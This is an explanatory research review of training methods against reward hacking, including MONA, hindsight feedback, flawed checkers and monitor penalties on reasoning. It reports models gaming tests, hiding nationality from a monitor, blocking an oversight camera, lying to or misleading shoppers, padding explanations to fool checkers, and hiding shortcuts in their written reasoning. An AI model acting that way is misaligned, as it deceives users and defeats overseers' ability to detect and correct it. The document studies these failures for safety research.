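Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

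The algorithm needs only a small change to a standard policy gradient method:

1. The agent carries out whole tasks as usual.
2. The trainer cuts each run into separate episodes of one step.
3. The trainer adds the overseer's approval to each step's reward, unless the reward already includes it.
4. The usual update treats each step as a complete task.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer gives a reward of up to 0.1 for correct tests, and the program earns a reward equal to the share of the tests it passes. The agent's code would pass 60% of a varied set of tests and 100% of a trivial set. Both sets are correct, so either one earns 0.1 at the first step. Ordinary training favors the trivial tests because they lead to a total reward of 1.1, compared with 0.7 for the varied tests. MONA favors neither set because it counts only the first-step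 reward when training the agent's choice of tests.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive under its objective to influence the current state, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. It therefore still has an incentive to make the overseer overrate the current action.

They also prove that good approval can make up for the short horizon. If r^A is the value of the next state under some expert policy, MONA picks the action with the highest value under that policy. By the policy improvement theorem, the resulting policy is at least as good as the expert's. In the two-choice task, an expert who would pick x leads the learner to Right, as the prover did, and one who would pick y leads it to Left.

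### Tests, loans and a camera

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first two, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether they passed later rewards back to earlier actions.

In the first setting, the programming task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for each problem and then the code. Another copy of the model graded the tests for validity and correctness but not coverage. By about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

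The approval in this experiment didn't reward varied tests. The MONA agent probably kept writing them because nothing discouraged it. The researchers had also told the model to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, and they think this subtly affected what it learned.

In the second setting, the agent summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalized any reference to the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that the right decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A right decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

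Ordinary training went above that limit and came close to a perfect score, while the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The agent had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, presenting the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, but the MONA agent's score stayed at about 0.4. The MONA agent missed more than half of the available reward, but that part depended on information it wasn't supposed to use.

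The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded references to nationality, but the agent still hid them. They suspect the model already avoided mentioning nationality before this training.

The third setting was a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box pushed into the hole and a penalty of 0.01 for each move. A camera was supposed to end the task after the first box, but the agent could block it with one box and then push in both. The agent pushed in one box as intended when its horizon was one step, but learned to block the camera when its horizon was longer.

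*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analyzed data the MONA team released from a version trained with PPO. In 91.5% of cases, the ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice, and in 7.7% it did the task as intended. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of cases.

The approval in the grid came from a policy that already behaved as intended. The results show that a short horizon lets good approval determine what the agent learns, but they don't show that a real overseer could supply such approval. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without cheating at some horizons. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task.

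### Why approval can't come from rollouts

Sampled completions would be a convenient source of approval, and Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan task. A frozen model read the agent's summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision was used as the approval for the summary. Although the agent was still trained one step at a time, it again learned to hide nationality, using a tone that led the frozen model to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones.

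The researchers therefore rule out approval that depends on an action's observed consequences. This excludes labels from sampled completions, such as Math-Shepherd's, and provers' success rates. The frozen model here is a prover, and its success rate rose because the summary contained forbidden information.

They list six sources of approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| Source of approval | Who continues | Is the result predicted or observed? |
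|---|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the task | Overseer | Predicted |
| The overseer judges how useful the action will be to the agent | Agent | Predicted |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes either forecast | Overseer or agent | Predicted |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real | Overseer | Observed |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Agent | Observed |
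| The agent finishes the task for real | Agent | Observed |

The last source recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. A prediction market is riskier than an overseer's own forecast because traders might notice the hidden nationality and predict a high reward without telling the overseer why.

### An imagined continuation

Approval based on a forecast doesn't depend on what the agent does next, but it can still depend on what the overseer assumes. In the algebra example, an overseer who imagines finishing the problem themselves would approve of step A and reject step B, which contains a sign error. An overseer who has seen this model get the algebra wrong after A and correct the sign error after B might approve of B.

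The second overseer estimates the model's policy value without sampling from the model. The overseer's approval, like a human trainer's marks, depends on the policy the overseer believes the model has, so it changes only when the overseer notices that the model has improved.

Farquhar and colleagues expect that overseers will often be right to assume the agent will take the later steps itself, because people can recognize a good plan more easily than they can make one. They describe the approval in their main experiments as based on this assumption. An overseer who approved only steps they could follow up themselves would hold back an agent that is better at the task than they are.

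Neither forecast is purely a judgment of whether the action is sound. An overseer who predicts only whether the sales report will be finished could approve of using the administrator's password. To reject it, the overseer also has to count the broken rule against it.

### Feedback after a simulated outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, start from the opposite concern, that when raters score a conversation as soon as it ends, the AI's own words influence their forecast of how useful its advice will be. Their method, "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", simulates the user's decision and its result before asking for feedback.

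In simplified form, the two kinds of feedback estimate:

- Foresight value: Σ b(w | conversation) · U(w)
- Hindsight value: Σ P(w) · U(w)

The sums run over possible facts about the world, w. U(w) is the expected benefit of the user's decision if w is true, b is what the user believes after the conversation, and P is the probability distribution of a world model that hasn't been given the conversation.

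Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. A satisfactory purchase is worth 1, an unsatisfactory one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer buys nothing, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it claims that a television has 8K and the customer is 90% sure this is true, the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The hindsight value is −1 if the world model has the right facts. The world model can be wrong about the television, but lying to the customer doesn't add to its errors.

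Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop where only the chatbot could see the features of three products. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the customer, simulated the results and chose the better of two conversations. With "partial hindsight", the customer learned only about the product they had bought. Buying the cheapest suitable product was worth 1, and buying a more expensive suitable one was worth less. The table gives the results for a Llama 2 chatbot with 7 billion parameters, trained with PPO.

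| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True benefit to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, 70-billion-parameter world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, the chatbot's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, customers were very satisfied but mostly bought the wrong thing. Training with the weaker, less accurate world model still benefited customers on average. In simulated restaurant and course recommendations, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered the real benefit.

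In the user study, 200 people, split evenly between two chatbots based on Llama 3, tried to buy a product with a required feature. They rated the service after deciding what to do. Those who had bought a product then learned whether it had the feature, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the study used these returns to measure the regret rate.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
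|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots.

People tested the finished chatbots but didn't supply the feedback that trained them. Liang and colleagues checked the simulated customer separately in ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each. Its preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time.

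The experiments also don't show how much of the benefit comes from hindsight. A television either had 8K resolution or didn't before the chatbot said anything, so a rater with the product list could have marked the false claim as wrong immediately, without a simulated purchase. That rater would be judging soundness, and the shop experiments don't compare RLHS with ratings of that kind.

### Which judgment the AI can distort

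In response to RLHS, Farquhar and colleagues say they regard telling users what they want to hear as single-step reward hacking, which MONA isn't meant to prevent. They worry that judging actions in hindsight brings back multi-step reward hacking, as it did when a frozen model made the loan decisions. They would rather keep the forecast and help overseers judge single steps better.

The results are compatible because the AI could distort something different in each experiment. Shoppers knew only what the chatbot told them, but the chatbot couldn't change the product list that determined the result. The programming agent wrote the tests that determined its result, but the overseer could read them before any code existed.

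A misleading action scores higher than an honest one when it distorts the score by more than the real difference between them. In the television example, lying is worse than honesty by 1, but it raises the forecast by 1.80, from −1 to 0.80, so judging in advance rewards the lie and judging by the result doesn't. In the programming example, if code written for trivial tests would pass none of a good set and the honest code would pass 60%, the real difference is 60 percentage points. The trivial tests raise the observed result by 100 points, from 0 to 100%, so judging by the result rewards the deception.

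| Task | Can the AI distort the forecast? | Can it distort the observed result? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping advice | Easily, by making false claims | Only by hiding better options |
| Code checked by the agent's own tests | With difficulty, if the overseer reads the tests | Easily, by writing trivial tests |
| Boxes and a camera | With difficulty, if blocking the camera is visibly suspicious | Easily, by blocking the camera |
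| Advice on policy over decades | Probably, by arguing persuasively | Unclear, and the result comes too late for training |

A chatbot trained with partial hindsight did hide a better option in the shop. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had one for $950 and another for $770. The chatbot described the expensive one as the only suitable choice. The customer bought it and learned that it had adjustable racks, but not that the cheaper one did too. The purchase was worth 770/950, or 0.81, instead of 1. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices. Showing the rater all three products would expose this concealment.

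### Objections to MONA

A reader of *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, objected that an agent trained on approval might learn to impress the overseer while accomplishing little. The reader's example was an agent that operates a computer. Shah replied that an overseer might carelessly approve of clicking "Menu" when the agent should book a table, but would then see the mistake and approve of going back. Shah expected the agent to be inefficient but not useless, and suggested letting the overseer see the immediate result of each click. This would allow a little hindsight while keeping later results out of the score.

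This reply addresses honest mistakes better than deliberate deception. In some runs, the programming agent wrote code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer, which it could do in a single step. A penalty on long programs removed the incentive to do this. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and argue that a single small step is easier to check and does less damage than a long plan.

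The AI researcher Richard Ngo has questioned myopic training on different grounds. He argues that an agent could form long-term goals for other reasons and pursue them through its own reasoning, regardless of the time horizon used in training. Farquhar and colleagues accept this as a reasonable concern. Their theorem shows only that the training objective doesn't reward setting up a later reward hack.

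MONA also keeps an AI from learning good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer scoring the move in advance would probably have rejected it. The researchers therefore advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still detect and correct. They designed MONA for much stronger systems, whose failures people might not notice.

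A large training run would also need more approval than people can give, so a model would have to learn to provide it. Heath tried this in the camera grid. One classifier predicted the probability of intended behavior, another predicted the probability of cheating, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with ideal approval.

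Heath used 1,536 training steps for that run, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Longer training could make the agent competent or teach it to exploit the classifiers' mistakes.

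## How training exploits errors in each kind of score

MONA keeps later results out of an agent's scores, but the scores then depend on an overseer's approval, so training also reinforces actions that the overseer approves by mistake. Forecasts of success can reinforce an unsound habit even when the forecasts are accurate at every moment, because training the model also changes its chances of success.

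### Practice raises the score

Suppose a model can solve a kind of problem by a sound method or an unsound one, and could learn to succeed every time with either. It now uses each method half the time, and succeeds in 30% of its attempts with the sound method and 60% of its attempts with the unsound one.

Each round of training makes a route more likely in proportion to its success rate, as in the success conditioning that Russo analyzes. It also gives the model practice with the routes it uses. We assume that a route's failure rate halves in a round if the model uses only that route, and falls by a quarter if the model uses it half the time.

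| Rounds of training | Share of attempts by the unsound route | Success by the sound route | Success by the unsound route | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| 1 | 67% | 48% | 70% | 63% |
| 2 | 75% | 56% | 80% | 74% |
| 5 | 89% | 68% | 96% | 93% |
| 10 | 98% | 73% | 99.8% | 99% |

Practice on the unsound route raises its success rate, which raises its score, which leads to more practice. The sound route could also have reached 100%, but it never gets above about 74% because the model stops using it. In the Left and Right example, the learner in a similar loop ended up with less reward than it could have had, but this model ends up succeeding almost every time, so a developer who looks only at results would see nothing wrong.

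The outcome depends on which route starts ahead. If the trainer allowed only the sound route for one round, its success rate would rise to 65%. If the model could then choose freely between the routes, starting from an even split, the loop would begin to favor the sound route.

Skills overlap more in a real model, so practice at algebra would probably help on both routes, which would weaken the loop. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A model that understood how its scores were calculated could also influence them deliberately.

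### Reasoning that only one model can use

A step's policy value measures only how much the text helps the model that continues from it. Suppose a model writes a terse line that leaves out three steps of algebra. It finishes correctly 90% of the time because it can supply the missing steps itself, and it would do equally well from the full working. Training on policy values then favors neither version, so a length penalty would push the model toward the terse one, even though a weaker reader might finish correctly 20% of the time from the terse line and 70% from the full working.

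Researchers have tried to make models write for weaker readers by training them with a checker. In prover-verifier games, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, a prover writes solutions and a less capable verifier estimates whether they are correct. Kirchner and colleagues applied the idea to grade-school maths problems in 2024. Their prover reached 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model trained only to give right answers. They called this gap the legibility tax.

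Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between a solver, which learns only to get the right answer, and a translator, which learns to rewrite the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check. A second, "sneaky" translator tries to pass off wrong answers as correct, which teaches the verifier to resist tricks. On grade-school problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained in the older way.

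Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translator only has to preserve the solver's answer, not its reasoning, so a clear translation might show different reasoning from what the solver used.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured how much the reasoning of 12 open models helps weaker ones. They gave two small models the beginning of a solution, asked them to finish it, and averaged their accuracy over beginnings of different lengths. This average is a policy value under a weaker policy, the same kind of quantity as a prover's success rate.

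Across 84,396 solutions to maths, science and logic problems, more accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the small models less. The correlation was fairly weak, at −0.39, and barely changed after adjusting for length. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for usefulness, but the third most accurate, Kimi-K2-Thinking, ranked first. The comparison doesn't show that training on policy values caused the differences, because these models differ in many other ways.

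Two other studies suggest that compression is the main problem. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) describes an experiment in which models received another model's reasoning without its final answer. How much this helped depended on the recipient's ability only when the reasoning was highly compressed. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) reports that models given another model's complete reasoning came within half a percentage point of that model's accuracy on competition maths, and within four points on logic puzzles. This is an easier test because complete reasoning usually includes the answer.

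### When the judge is wrong

In practice, a person, a model or a program scores soundness, and any of them can be wrong. Training another model doesn't change the judge's verdict on a given step, but it does change the judge's error rate, because it changes which steps the judge sees.

Suppose 70% of a model's steps are sound, 29% contain ordinary mistakes and 1% contain an unusual mistake that the judge always misses. The judge accepts 90% of the sound steps and rejects all those with ordinary mistakes, so its verdicts are right 92% of the time.

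Suppose the model repeatedly learns to imitate the steps the judge accepted. The ordinary mistakes disappear after one round. But the unusual mistake becomes more common relative to sound steps in every round, because the judge always accepts it and sometimes rejects sound steps. After 40 rounds, it appears in about half of all steps. The judge now accepts 95% of steps, but only 46% of its verdicts are right.

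Developers usually can't watch this happen because they have no perfect judge to compare scores against. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that has one. A language model with 4 billion parameters had to explain why an access rule allowed or blocked a request from an AI agent. Each request had ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations, which gave 124,416 possible requests.

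A program can apply a rule to every possible request, so it can find exactly which features determined a decision. It lists each minimal sufficient reason, a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and that stops doing so if any feature is dropped. The exact score for an explanation combines two measures by their harmonic mean:

- Precision: the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason.
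- Recall: the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites, using whichever reason fits best.

The score also includes penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

### Training against seven flawed checkers

Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven flawed versions of this checker, modeled on checkers that developers use. Before any training, they audited the checkers on generated explanations of known quality. The main result was each checker's selection error, which is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations. A checker that guesses at random has a selection error of 0.5.

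They trained the model for 150 steps with each checker, while the exact checker scored the same explanations without affecting the training. The model's true score before training was 0.73. The last column gives its true score on new rules after training, with two figures where they did two runs.

| Checker | Flaw | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
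| Decision only | Ignores the reasons | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores surplus features | 0.21 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Recall only | Ignores surplus features | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Noisy, 5% | Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| Noisy, 15% | Misreads 15% | 0.14 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Noisy, 30% | Misreads 30% | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.03 | 0.84, 0.81 |
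| Outdated rule | Lacks one clause of the rule | 0.02–0.04 | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Language model | Misjudges some citations | 0.09 | 0.87 |

The model exploited the sufficiency checker by padding its explanations with extra features. This checker tests only whether the cited features are enough to guarantee the decision, so extra features don't lower the score. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. Its recall was perfect but its precision was 3/8, which gives a true score of about 0.55 before penalties. In the first run, the checker's average score on new rules reached 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.67. The recall-only checker uses a different formula but also fails to penalize extra features, and the model exploited it in the same way.

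The decision-only checker instead failed because nearly every explanation stated the right decision and got full marks, so 137 of the 150 updates had no score differences to learn from. Random noise slowed learning or reversed it, but didn't teach the model a way to exploit the scores.

The coarse and outdated checkers often gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations correctly, and they did little or no harm. The language model judge also did no measurable harm. Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected the model to exploit the judge because its scores during training looked too generous. The audit was a better predictor, since it found that the judge ranked explanations well and was slightly too strict.

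### Generous errors and strict errors

Arunkumar and colleagues call a checker optimistic if its scores are too high on average, and pessimistic if they are too low. They define damage as the true score after training with the exact checker minus the true score after training with the flawed one. In their first set of runs, it was roughly:

- Optimistic checkers: damage ≈ 1.81 · s · u
- Pessimistic checkers: damage ≈ 0.77 · s · u

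Here s is the selection error on the training rules and u is the share of updates that had differences to learn from. For the same amount of misranking, a generous checker therefore did about 2.3 times as much damage as a strict one. The proposed explanation is that a generous checker trains the model towards some bad behavior by rewarding it, while a strict checker mostly wastes good examples.

The repeat runs used different software, a second model and other changes. Training with the sufficiency checker lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs, and clearly in seven. Generous errors again did more damage, by a factor of 3.2, with an uncertainty range of 1.0 to 10.5. The damage from the sufficiency checker was much smaller than in the first runs, between 0.02 and 0.10 compared with about 0.22. None of the explanations tested accounted for the difference. The direction of the effect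 is therefore better supported than its size.

They recommend auditing a checker before training and preferring errors that are too strict to errors that are too generous. But an audit can find only the weaknesses that its examples reveal. Their audit included padded explanations, so it could detect the flaw that training later exploited. Without those examples, the sufficiency checker might have passed the audit.

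Even with an exact score, the problem can go undetected when the task changes. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested the trained models on real access policies, the model that had learned to pad still cited nearly every feature. It got the highest overall score of any model they compared, because citing every feature lowers precision only slightly when most features matter.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

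A monitor that penalizes bad behavior is also a judge, and its missed detections are generous errors. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyzes the incentives of an agent that is rewarded for completing a task and penalized when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. In the sales report example, using the administrator's password raises the chance of finishing from 50% to 90%. If the penalty for each detected use equals the reward for finishing, the monitor must catch more than 40% of uses for the password to lower the agent's expected reward.

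Training also favors versions of the violation that the monitor is less likely to catch. Baum argues that further training can therefore make an agent less safe, and that a better monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive.

In October 2026, Google reported an accident of this kind. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model.

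Over the course of training, mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, but features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. An overseer who looked only at the drop in mentions would have concluded that the penalty was working.

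In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scorer, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, but only taking fewer would have made its work sounder. Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

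OpenAI had studied the same risk deliberately. *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, reports that a language model could detect reward hacking much better by reading an agent's reasoning than by watching only its actions and outputs. When the researchers added this monitor to the training reward, light training produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but heavier training taught agents to hide their intentions while continuing to cheat.

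Reasoning can also become misleading without a penalty aimed at its content. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models trained with a common penalty for moving too far from the original model. They learned to cheat while writing as if they were honestly solving the problem. This may be because honest-sounding text stays closer to what the original model would have written.

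If developers leave written reasoning out of the reward, it remains more useful for catching bad behavior, but they give up a direct way to train it.

### Letting outcomes limit the step judge

Consensus filtering reduces errors in a judge's training labels, but the resulting judge still makes some mistakes. A developer can limit the harm by using verified outcomes to decide when the judge's verdicts count.

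Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, apply this to GRPO, which learns nothing from the final-answer check when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong. Before training, this happened on 46% of competition problems for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and on 42% for one with 7 billion. VeriGate has three cases:

- If some answers are right and some are wrong, only the final-answer check counts.
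- If all the answers are wrong, a process reward model scores the steps. Each step's credit is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, compared with the average credit in the group.
- If all the answers are right, the problem adds nothing to the reward signal.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the six maths benchmarks.

| Training reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
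|---|---|---|
| Final answers, standard GRPO | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Final answers, improved GRPO (Dr. GRPO) | 26.6% | – |
| Product of the step scores | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| VeriGate's step credit on every problem | 21.7% | – |
| VeriGate | 27.8% | 43.6% |

Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements of about 20% and 12% over standard GRPO. These figures average the relative gain on each benchmark, which gives a lot of weight to small changes on hard tests. The larger model's 50% gain on the AIME contest, for example, is one extra problem out of 30. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 and 1.6. Removing the gate had a larger effect, lowering the smaller model's score by about six points.

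The gate also reduced exploitation of the step judge. When Agrawal and colleagues rewarded the product of the step scores, the scores rose quickly while accuracy stayed nearly flat. They also scored solutions to hard problems with two reward models, the one used in training and another trained on the Math-Shepherd data. Solutions from the policy trained on the product averaged 0.51 with the first and 0.03 with the second. VeriGate's averaged 0.20 and 0.14, which suggests that it relied less on errors specific to one reward model. But the Math-Shepherd labels are forecasts of success, so this isn't a direct test of soundness. Both policies also got fewer than 2% of these problems right.

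VeriGate has several drawbacks. It needs a process reward model, and it relies on that model's scores for the hardest problems, where Agrawal and colleagues found them least reliable. Adding up later scores also makes the credit depend on the policy again, because the policy writes the later steps. Like adding up Q-values, it can favor longer solutions. The sums still seem to help, since a version without them averaged 25.3% with the smaller model.

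The gate also does nothing about unsound steps that lead to correct answers. In the algebra example, if some attempts reach 24 and others don't, VeriGate uses only the final answers. Step B, the line with the sign error, still gets credit whenever the model later repairs the error.

*Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (Liu and Xie, 2026) uses outcomes differently, to weight checks on the working. The model solves each problem by writing small Python functions, and hidden tests check each function. These checks count in full when the final answer is right and for a quarter as much when it is wrong. Among correctly formatted solutions, one with a right answer scores between 1.60 and 4.30 in total, and one with a wrong answer scores at most 1.45. Passing the tests therefore can't make up for a wrong answer, but when the answer is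 right, sound working still scores much higher than unsound working.

This training raised final-answer accuracy on 400 test problems to 67.50%, from 43.25% when the same model had only imitated worked examples. The share of solutions that also passed every check rose from 32.25% to 52.25%. The comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect, because the imitation-only model had no reinforcement learning. The method also needs hidden tests for the parts of every training problem. The guarantee about right and wrong answers covers only total rewards, since the method scores each function's code separately when it assigns credit.

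A formal proof checker is much harder to fool than a learned judge. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on logic questions whose answer is true, false or unknown. For each question, the model argues for all three answers and writes formal proofs for "true" and "false", which the proof checker Lean tests. One reward scores the whole response by its final answer. Another scores each argument separately and includes the result of Lean's check.

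The method beat the strongest alternatives by an average of 1.8% to 6.4% on six benchmarks, depending on the model. These figures include the benefit of letting the model revise failed proofs when it answers a question. Lean doesn't accept invalid proofs, but it checks them against a formal translation of the question, so a mistake in the translation can still produce a wrong verdict. And when the right answer is "unknown", Lean has no proof of it to check.
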